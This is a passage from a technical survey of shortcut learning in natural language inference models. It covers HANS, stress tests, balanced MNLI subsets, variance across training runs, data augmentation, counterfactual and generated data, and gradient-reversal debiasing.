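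Lower overlap cannot be the whole explanation either. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy and almost returned to normal, even though every copy lowers overlap further. In their errors, BERT and XLNet mostly called entailments neutral, as one would expect from models that treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, whereas RoBERTa mostly called neutral pairs entailments. A fall in accuracy on this test therefore doesn't establish reverse word-overlap bias unless the new errors are entailments that the model rejects.

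A model may fail a stress test because it lacks an ability, or only because its training data contained no similar examples. Liu and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by training the finished model further on a few examples from the test and checking whether it recovers. With 100 examples, ESIM closed more than 90% of the performance gap on both the word-overlap and negation tests and kept its accuracy on MNLI. They conclude that these two tests expose omissions in MNLI that are easy to fix.

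A model that scores better on a test after retraining may only have learned to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained the plain BiLSTM with a copy of every training example, with "and false is not true" added to the end of each copy. The model then scored 68.9% on the negation test, but only 49.0% when the test phrase was changed to "and green is not red".

### HANS: sentences built so that overlap is complete

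McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around the three nested overlap rules that they had counted in MNLI.

| Heuristic | It assumes that a premise entails ... | Example where it is right | Example where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
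| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of it | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete unit in its parse tree | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each heuristic has ten templates (sentence frames with slots), five for entailments and five for non-entailments. One template for the subsequence heuristic is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. McCoy and colleagues filled each template in 1,000 ways, which gives 30,000 pairs. They kept the three groups separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap group is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a complete grammatical unit of its premise.

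McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, which let them rule out two other explanations for a model's answers. First, a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it to the premise. They therefore chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so most sentences describe people doing things to other people. Second, a model could fail because it hadn't learned how a verb can be used. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", it has to know that "believed" can take a clause. So they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each of the patterns the template needs.

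"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, chosen because they represent sentences differently: the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which follows a parse tree; and BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the HANS scores split by heuristic and correct label.

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
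|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models almost always answered "entailment". Nine of the twelve scores on non-entailments are below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. A single overall HANS score would hide this pattern. BERT's six scores average 55%, which is close to chance, but its errors are mostly on non-entailments, while guessing would produce about as many errors on each label.

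BERT's few successes are concentrated in certain templates. In the lexical-overlap group, it correctly classified 39% of the non-entailments with conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, and 0% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". In the constituent group, it rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" or "unless" clause, but none of those taken from the main clause.

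The entailed half of HANS helps interpret the 39%. BERT wrongly rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs that *are* entailments, such as the premise "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with the hypothesis "The secretaries saw the actors". So it could distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent, but much of its apparent success came from a general tendency to reject hypotheses when the premise had this form. With passives, it accepted practically every hypothesis, whether or not the premise entailed it.

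HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, and three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%. The 76% comes from 95 workers, after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who got at least one of ten very easy control questions wrong, such as a pair of identical sentences. Some HANS constructions are known to mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. But the workers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments, so unlike the models, they were not simply saying yes whenever the words matched.

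McCoy and colleagues attribute the models' results mostly to the training data. BERT has grammatical ability, and they think it unlikely that training on MNLI, a far smaller body of text than BERT's pretraining data, removed it. They also note that earlier work found little sign that InferSent, a recurrent network trained on SNLI, builds the meaning of a sentence from its structure, while the same type of network clearly did so when the training task required it. The four models also did much better on HANS after training on similar examples, except that the decomposable attention model still failed where the answer depends on word order.

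SPINN's lead over ESIM suggests that architecture still makes some difference. BERT's lead over the other three models is harder to interpret because BERT differs from them in both its design and the amount of text it was trained on.

### Balanced sets drawn from MNLI

Zhou and Bansal took their test pairs from MNLI so that the pairs would resemble the training data. They built two sets of 1,100 examples. In each set, the shortcut predicts the correct label for half of the examples and the wrong one for the rest.

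For the overlap set, they ranked the pairs in the matched development set by Jaccard similarity and took the top 550 entailments and the top 550 non-entailments. For the contradiction-word set, they looked for pairs with "no", "any", "never", "anything" or "not" in the hypothesis and no negation in the premise, so that the word must have come from the crowd worker. The first four are the most frequent words for which more than half of the training examples are contradictions. For "not", the share is only 45.3%, but they included it because other studies focus on it. They accepted a pair with "not" only if the two sentences also overlapped heavily, because the bias seemed stronger in such pairs.

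The development set had too few non-contradictions of this kind, so Zhou and Bansal moved some from the training set. Their models therefore trained on slightly less data than usual, and their scores are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

They also extended the negation stress test to all five words. Each MNLI pair appears five times, each time with a different phrase at the end of the hypothesis, such as "and false is never true" or "and anything true is true". Some of the phrases, like "and false is no true", are ungrammatical.

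On each set, they report overall accuracy and hard-subset accuracy, which counts only the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On the balanced overlap set, the hard examples are the non-entailments, because high overlap suggests entailment. On the word-overlap stress test, they are the entailments, because the added phrase lowers the overlap. The table shows the results for a three-layer BiLSTM sentence encoder, which scored 69.8% on MNLI, and for BERT, which scored 82.3%. All figures are averages over five runs.

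| Test set | Hard examples | BiLSTM, all | BiLSTM, hard | BERT, all | BERT, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, contradiction words | non-contradictions | 70.5% | 45.7% | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Extended stress set, contradiction words | non-contradictions | 50.9% | 38.7% | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| Balanced, overlap | non-entailments | 76.3% | 59.4% | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| Stress test, word overlap | entailments | 58.2% | 37.6% | 58.1% | 6.5% |

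Because the two halves of a balanced set are equal in size, the accuracy on the easy half can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on the hard half. The BiLSTM got about 95% of the contradictions and 46% of the non-contradictions right, a gap of 50 points. BERT's gap was 26 points. On the overlap set, the gap was 34 points for the BiLSTM and 7 for BERT.

BERT thus looks almost unbiased on natural sentences with high overlap, although it failed on most of the non-entailments in HANS. It looks worst on the word-overlap stress test, where it got only 6.5% of the entailments right. If entailments make up a third of that set, BERT must have got about 84% of the other pairs right, slightly more than its usual accuracy, so nearly all the errors caused by the added phrase were on entailments. Zhou and Bansal take this as evidence that BERT still has a strong overlap bias despite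 its good score on the balanced set. However, the two scores measure opposite errors, and BERT may make one of them far more often than the other.

In both kinds of set, entailments and non-entailments can differ in how much their hypotheses overlap with their premises, even when equal numbers of each are taken from the top of a ranking. Entailments in MNLI tend to have more overlap, so the 550 entailments may well be closer copies of their premises than the 550 non-entailments. A model could then use the degree of overlap to score above chance on the balanced set, and hard-subset accuracy doesn't remove this weakness.

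The hard subset of the extended stress set combines entailment and neutral pairs. A low score on it doesn't show that the added word pushed the model toward contradiction, because the model may instead have labeled entailment pairs as neutral. Labeling entailment as neutral was the main new error in Naik and colleagues' negation test.

### Changing one word

Glockner and colleagues tested whether models know simple facts about words. They took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. A synonym or a more general word gives an entailment, and a word that excludes the original gives a contradiction, as when "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". All the new words occur in SNLI's training data. Crowd workers checked the results, which left 8,193 pairs.

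The task is easier for people than SNLI, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Models trained on SNLI scored much lower on it than on SNLI's own test set. Decomposable attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%, and ESIM from 87.9% to 65.6%. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, scored 85.8%.

Both word overlap and missing knowledge seem to affect ESIM's results. The model got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since it did badly on many contradictions whose sentences overlap just as much. It recognized only 21% of contradictions between ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th". Its accuracy depended heavily on how often a pair of words had occurred in training contradictions. It was 40.2% for pairs that had never occurred in one and 98.5% for pairs that had occurred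 at least 100 times.

Contradictions make up 87% of this test, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score higher than every model Glockner and colleagues tried. They advise using the test only alongside an ordinary test set. It has also lost most of its difficulty. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) report an average accuracy of 95.3% for BERT in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*.

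### How far to trust the scores

Template sentences differ from the ones people write. HANS repeats a small set of nouns, such as "lawyer", "actor" and "senator", and the stress tests use phrases that no one would say. A model may therefore fail because a sentence is strange rather than because the words overlap. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of HANS with MNLI suggests this explains a good part of the HANS result. Counterfactual checks, which change one feature of a sentence and keep the rest, come closer to isolating the cause.

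The way researchers merge labels can also affect the score, because HANS has two labels and the models have three. McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. Under this rule its answer is entailment, but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first would make it non-entailment, by 60% to 40%. In practice the choice made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label a probability above 50%.

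Merging neutral and contradiction into one label also changes chance accuracy. A model that picks one of the three original labels at random gets 33% of the entailments in HANS right and 67% of the non-entailments. A debiasing method could therefore raise accuracy on the non-entailments merely by making a model less confident, so researchers should check that accuracy on the entailments hasn't fallen by as much.

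The largest problem is that the same model can get very different scores from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. They behaved almost identically on MNLI, where any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, but their results differed widely on some parts of HANS.

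| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS non-entailments: lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| HANS non-entailments: subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS non-entailments: constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

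BERT's well-known 0% on subject–object swaps was partly bad luck, since the average run got 19% right. The failures on passives and on the subsequence group vary much less between runs. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. If they are right, BERT may or may not learn the overlap rule from MNLI, depending on the run.

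Zhou and colleagues explain why template-built tests vary so much more than ordinary ones. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over training runs on a test of N examples then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part comes from examples flipping between right and wrong independently, and it shrinks as the test gets larger. The second part comes from examples that flip together, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Sentences from one template tend to flip together because a model that learns to handle one usually handles the rest.

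BERT's overall accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 points over ten runs. It would have been 0.10 if predictions on different examples varied independently, so the 30,000 HANS pairs measure a model's score only about as precisely as 130 unrelated examples would. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.18. The stress tests have the same problem as HANS to a lesser degree, with 0.90 points against 0.19 for word overlap and 0.65 against 0.17 for negation.

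Choosing the best version of a model by its MNLI score, the usual practice, doesn't help much. Zhou and colleagues found that, during training, accuracy on HANS and several of the stress tests correlates only weakly with MNLI accuracy and can jump sharply from one saved version to the next. They recommend reporting the mean and variance over several runs, and giving the two parts of the variance separately.

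Many claims about debiasing rest on differences that are small compared with the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 12 points on the lexical-overlap non-entailments, two single runs of the same unmodified BERT will typically differ by more than 10 points. If a method and its baseline are each run once, the method must lead by about 34 points for the difference to exceed two standard errors. With five runs each, it must lead by about 15 points.

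## Can better training data remove the shortcuts?

Better training data removes the shortcuts only in part. When researchers add training examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, models do much better on test pairs that resemble those examples. They usually improve much less on other pairs where the same shortcut fails, and sometimes they learn a new shortcut from the added examples. Researchers also disagree about whether a dataset without any patterns that allow shortcuts would be desirable.

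### Repeating exceptions and adding artificial examples

Zhou and Bansal tried two ways of changing MNLI's training data. The first was to repeat examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. For word overlap, they repeated the non-entailments with the highest Jaccard similarity. For contradiction words, they repeated entailment and neutral pairs with a word such as "never" in the hypothesis but not in the premise. The second was to add artificial examples built like the stress tests, by appending a phrase such as "and true is true" to the hypothesis and keeping the original label. In each experiment, they added 500, 20,000 or 50,000 examples.

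The table gives hard-subset accuracy for word overlap. The hard examples are non-entailments in the balanced set and entailments in the stress test.

| Training data | BiLSTM, balanced set | BiLSTM, stress test | BERT, balanced set | BERT, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 59.4% | 37.6% | 87.0% | 6.5% |
| + 500 repeated | 61.5% | 31.0% | 87.9% | 7.4% |
| + 20,000 repeated | 64.1% | 37.3% | 87.2% | 7.6% |
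| + 50,000 repeated | 64.7% | 29.5% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| + 500 artificial | 61.3% | 66.2% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| + 20,000 artificial | 58.8% | 72.9% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| + 50,000 artificial | 58.6% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Training BERT on a set that includes 500 artificial examples, about 0.1% of the total, raises its accuracy on the stress test from 6.5% to 82.4%, which is about its ordinary accuracy on MNLI. Its accuracy on the natural pairs stays at 87.0%. BERT seems to have learned only to ignore the added phrase, rather than anything more general about overlap.

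BERT had little room to improve on the balanced overlap set, and the artificial examples targeted a different error. They teach a model not to reject entailments with low overlap, whereas the balanced set tests whether it accepts non-entailments with high overlap. But the results for contradiction words show the same pattern, even though neither problem applies there. With 500 artificial examples, BERT's hard-subset accuracy rose from 41.9% to 81.9% on the extended stress set, but only from 71.2% to 71.9% on the balanced one.

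Repeating natural examples had almost no effect on BERT. It raised the BiLSTM's accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments from 59.4% to 64.7%, but the BiLSTM's overall accuracy on the balanced set only rose from 76.3% to 76.4%, so its accuracy on the entailments must have fallen from about 93% to 88%. It answered "non-entailment" more often when overlap was high, but was not much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. This may be because copies give an example more weight in training without adding new sentences to learn from.

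Both methods also require knowing the bias in advance. Zhou and Bansal mention that models tend to predict neutral when the input contains "also", and there are too many such words to correct for them one at a time.

### Adding sentences that depend on word order

The phrase "and true is true" is unrelated to sentence structure, so examples that depend on grammar might teach a model more. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs to MNLI's training data, covering all thirty types of pair in HANS. BERT and ESIM then got nearly everything in HANS right. The decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, still classified just 26% of the non-entailments that test the plain overlap rule correctly.

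To check whether BERT had just memorized the thirty types, McCoy and colleagues trained it five more times, leaving out six types each time, and tested it on the missing ones. On these unseen types, BERT's average accuracy was 56% for the fifteen types of non-entailment, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. However, its accuracy for the fifteen types of entailment fell from 98% to 73%.

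Accuracy varied widely between the types that make up these averages. BERT got 100% on subject–object swaps without having trained on them, but only 8% on non-entailments with conjunctions. It got 0% on passives, for both entailments and non-entailments. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, the training set still contained non-entailed ones, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". BERT probably learned a new shortcut from these, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

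The training also helped on a test set from other researchers, in which the model must judge whether one comparison entails another with the same words in a different order. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

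Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to test whether BERT represents the necessary grammar but didn't learn from MNLI to use it. If so, a few examples of a single construction might improve its performance on several. If BERT never learned the grammar, it would need many examples of each construction, and training on one wouldn't help with the others.

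Min et al. (2020) swapped the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. They used each original sentence as a premise and the swapped version as its hypothesis, with the label non-entailment. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of these labels are doubtful with verbs like "meet", because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. The table compares the HANS accuracy of these models with the average of 100 runs trained on MNLI alone.

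| HANS pairs | Correct label | MNLI only | + 101 | + 405 | + 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | non-entailment | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – relative clauses | non-entailment | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – passives | non-entailment | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Lexical overlap | entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
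| Subsequence | non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence | entailment | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent | non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent | entailment | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The improvement on relative clauses, which weren't in the added data, suggests that BERT already had some of the grammar it needed. Shuffling the words of MNLI sentences and giving them random labels didn't produce a reliable gain, so the effect seems to depend on grammatical changes. Min and colleagues conclude that a small amount of added data is enough for some constructions, but that BERT may not represent passives well enough for this to work.

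The improvement is less impressive than the first row of the table suggests, because accuracy on entailments fell. In the lexical-overlap group, average accuracy over the two labels rose from 62% to 75%, so BERT did get better at telling them apart. In the subsequence group, the average rose only from 52% to 54%, because losses on entailments mostly offset the gains on non-entailments. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 57% to 62% with the largest set, and to 63% with the middle one.

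### Counterfactuals and generated data

Another approach is to change existing examples just enough to change their labels. A model that relies on a word in the hypothesis will then get one of the two versions wrong. *PairCFR* (2024) describes a human-edited version of SNLI in which annotators revised premises and hypotheses to produce four such *counterfactuals* for each of 2,266 originals, or 9,064 in total.

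In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared models trained on counterfactual SNLI data with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. The counterfactual data, which costs more to collect, didn't help the models generalize better and sometimes made them less robust on challenge examples.

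Generating the data automatically makes it possible to be much more selective. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained the language model GPT-2 to write NLI examples and then filtered out those that would strengthen a shortcut. Their filter uses a statistical test from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a feature, such as a word, occurs in n examples and a share p̂ of them have a particular label. With three labels, the test computes

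z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

A high z means the share is further from one third than chance would explain. In SNLI, "nobody is" has a z of about 60 for contradiction. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, has a z of 2.4, which isn't unusual when checking thousands of words.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. They built the new dataset in batches. For each batch, they found the strongest features in the data so far and rejected any new example that would reinforce them. This filter would have rejected about 85% of the examples GPT-2 generated after training on SNLI. GPT-2 had evidently learned the crowd workers' habits too, so Wu and colleagues trained it further to avoid those habits.

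After training on the filtered version of MNLI, BERT-base scored 67.7% on HANS, up from 54.4%, a gain well beyond the variation between runs (standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.6 points). Larger models gained less. When trained on all of MNLI plus the filtered examples, BERT-base gained 8.2 points on HANS and RoBERTa-large gained 2.9, which is about the size of the variation between its runs. On SNLI, filtering raised accuracy on the hard examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 90.5% to 88.1%.

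Newer language models can write counterfactuals directly. In December 2025, Román Jaimes selected SNLI examples that contain any of the 20 phrases most strongly tied to each label and had GPT-5 mini edit the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the label changed. In one example, GPT-5 mini edited a premise about two boys on a trampoline to say they were jumping "inside", which changed the label for the hypothesis "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. Two language models checked each edit, and he kept only the edits that both approved.

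Because the hypothesis is identical in both versions, a model that looks only at the hypothesis must get at least one of them wrong. Román Jaimes therefore measured *consistency*, the share of pairs for which a model labels both versions correctly. He fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small in two ways:

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| then originals and their counterfactuals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
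| then the same, with an equal number of other SNLI examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The third method, which he calls dynamic balanced sampling, draws a new random sample of SNLI examples for each pass over the data. He attributes the second method's lower accuracy to forgetting. Another possible cause is that only a sixth of the examples in the edited set are neutral, because the edits never produce a neutral label. Adding ordinary SNLI examples would correct both problems.

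The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the 468 test counterfactuals come from the same process as the training ones, so ELECTRA may partly have learned how GPT-5 mini edits a caption. Zhou and Bansal's results show how misleading this kind of test can be. He also tested only one small model and didn't use HANS, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method reduces word-overlap bias.

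Generated data could also make the shortcuts worse, especially if a model trains on text from another model with the same bias. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* with two copies of Llama-2-7B. They trained one to write MNLI-style examples and the other to classify them, then trained the classifier further on the generated examples. They expected its MNLI accuracy to rise and its HANS accuracy to fall.

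Only one of the six starting classifiers, the one trained on 20,000 MNLI examples, showed a clear, steady drop in HANS accuracy as the amount of generated data grew. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. Adding real MNLI data usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding generated data did.

The reason may be that the generated examples weren't much more biased than the real ones. Full overlap occurred in 3.9% of the generated entailments and 1.6% of those in MNLI, but it was also about twice as common in the generated non-entailments as in MNLI's. A pair with full overlap was an entailment about 92% of the time in the generated data and 90% in MNLI. Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set in which every entailment had full overlap and nothing else did. Training on that set drove accuracy on the lexical-overlap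 non-entailments toward zero.

### Should a dataset have no simple patterns at all?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, any correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't decide on the basis of that word alone, because the review might be sarcastic or say "not amazing". They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature gives any information about the label:

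p(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels)

They then show why people are unlikely to produce such data. Suppose there are two labels. Whenever annotators think of an example that combines a certain word with the first label, they discard it with probability r and think of another. The second label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the examples containing that word. If r is 0.2, its share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% and only makes the deviation easier to detect.

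This standard is very strict. Even "in the", which Román Jaimes treated as noise, counts as an artifact, because it is so common in SNLI that its z for contradiction is about 33. Gardner and colleagues' significance level implies a threshold of only about 5. They do have some evidence that weak correlations matter. When they gave an SNLI-trained model single words with no other text, the words with the highest z for each label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the lowest-z words. Real premises are longer than one word, so this may overstate the effect in full sentences.

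Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words isn't enough to remove the shortcuts, and that balancing much more would remove what a model is supposed to learn. They illustrate the first point with four training examples:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

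Each word appears once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorize the four word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset, because "not good" would be positive as often as negative. Likewise, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn from a dataset of longer texts.

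They also argue that some of these correlations are useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows only that someone received one should assume that person is happy. A model trained on data where recipients are happy only half the time couldn't make that assumption. Zhou and Bansal make a similar point about word overlap, which they think naturally goes with entailment.

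Balancing overlap would make MNLI quite unnatural. Based on McCoy and colleagues' count of the pairs with full overlap, reducing the share of entailments among them to one third would require deleting about 94% of those entailments or adding about 4,000 non-entailments of a kind that crowd workers rarely write.

The two sides partly agree. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is sensible if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, and object only if the goal is a machine that understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalization. Using these correlations raises i.i.d. accuracy but lowers accuracy on a stress test, so whether to remove them depends partly on which of the two matters more for a given use.

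Schwartz and Stanovsky propose instead giving models more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, letting them decline to answer, and training them on fewer examples. Using fewer examples looks doubtful as a remedy for word-overlap bias, because BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS example after training on only 32 MNLI examples per label. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that a model can learn shortcuts from a small sample. The problem may not arise if the examples appear only in a prompt and the model's weights don't change.

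A model may still be biased toward word overlap even when overlap doesn't predict the right answer in its training data. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) trained models on SWAG, a dataset in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence from several options. A classifier that uses only word overlap scores 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% on MNLI. When the researchers replaced one of the wrong options with a scrambled copy of the original sentence, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key", the models mostly chose the scrambled copy, and their accuracy fell below chance.

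## Does it help to strip label information from word and sentence vectors?

Stripping label information helps only slightly, and only with some shortcuts. Correcting the training data requires knowing the bias in advance, so researchers have also tried training models to keep label information out of their word or sentence vectors. When Zhou and Bansal did this, it slightly reduced contradiction-word bias but did not reduce word-overlap bias. Others applied the same technique, gradient reversal, to hypothesis vectors. Their models usually did slightly better on other datasets, but a newly trained classifier could still recover much of the information the technique was supposed to remove.

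### How gradient reversal works

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for image classifiers that train on one kind of image and must work on another. In its network, an encoder turns the input into a vector, and a classifier predicts the label from that vector. A second small classifier, the adversary, predicts information that the vector should not contain, in this case which kind of image the input was.

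Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a vector and passes it to the classifier and the adversary.
2. Both make a prediction, which gives two losses, L_c for the classifier and L_adv for the adversary.
3. The classifier and the adversary each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the classifier's loss and *raise* the adversary's.

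With θ for the encoder's weights and μ for the size of the step, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_c/∂θ − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ )

The number λ sets how strongly the adversary affects the encoder. Without the second minus sign, this would be ordinary training on two tasks. In practice, programmers add a layer between the encoder and the adversary that leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

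Suppose one entry of a word's vector is high for "never" and "nobody", and the adversary has learned to predict contradiction when it is high. Ordinary training would widen the gap between this entry's values for those words and its values for other words, but the reversed gradient narrows it. The adversary then learns to use another difference, and the encoder reduces that one too.

In Ganin and Lempitsky's problem, the adversary and the classifier predict different things, whereas in NLI they predict the same label, the adversary from less of the input. Removing label information therefore conflicts with representing the sentence fully. In SNLI, for example, any vector that clearly records the phrase "nobody is" also reveals the label. The encoder has to either discard part of the sentence's meaning or store it in a form that the adversary cannot use.

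### Zhou and Bansal's experiment

Zhou and Bansal added an adversary to their BiLSTM sentence encoder and trained the whole model with the loss

L = L_c − λ / (l_p + l_h) · L_adv

Here l_p and l_h are the numbers of words in the premise and the hypothesis. L_adv adds up the adversary's losses over all these words, so dividing by the total length turns the sum into an average. They tried three versions, which differ in what the adversary sees:

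- **Word only:** the vector of a single word.
- **Word and other sentence:** the vector of a word, together with the sentence vector of the sentence that the word is *not* in.
- **Sentence only:** the vector of one whole sentence.

Training was more stable when it started from an already trained model, so they chose one of average accuracy and trained it further with λ set to 1. As before, the hard examples in the balanced sets are the non-contradictions and the non-entailments.

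| Adversary sees | MNLI | Contradiction words, balanced: all | Contradiction words, balanced: hard | Overlap, balanced: all | Overlap, balanced: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 70.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 75.4% | 58.5% |
| word only | 67.8% | 70.3% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 56.2% |
| word and other sentence | 67.9% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 74.5% | 54.5% |
| sentence only | 67.2% | 68.9% | 47.3% | 73.8% | 55.5% |

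The word-only version did best, gaining 4.2 points on the hard examples for contradiction words. But accuracy on the whole balanced set fell slightly, so accuracy on the contradictions must have dropped from about 96% to 91%. The model predicted contradiction less often but was no better at separating contradictions from other examples. The gain is also less than twice the 2.3-point standard deviation between ordinary training runs on these examples.

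All three versions made word-overlap bias worse and lowered MNLI scores by at least two points. On the overlap stress test, where the hard examples are entailments, accuracy on the hard subset fell from 40.2% to between 29.1% and 39.6%, but ordinary runs vary so much on this test that the drop may mean little. Zhou and Bansal also tried other values of λ, other optimizers, and freezing the main model for part of training, but none of these produced a significant improvement.

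### Why overlap survives

Zhou and Bansal's explanation is that overlap is a relation between two sentences. Even if no individual word's vector predicts a label, a classifier can still check whether the same vectors appear in both sentences.

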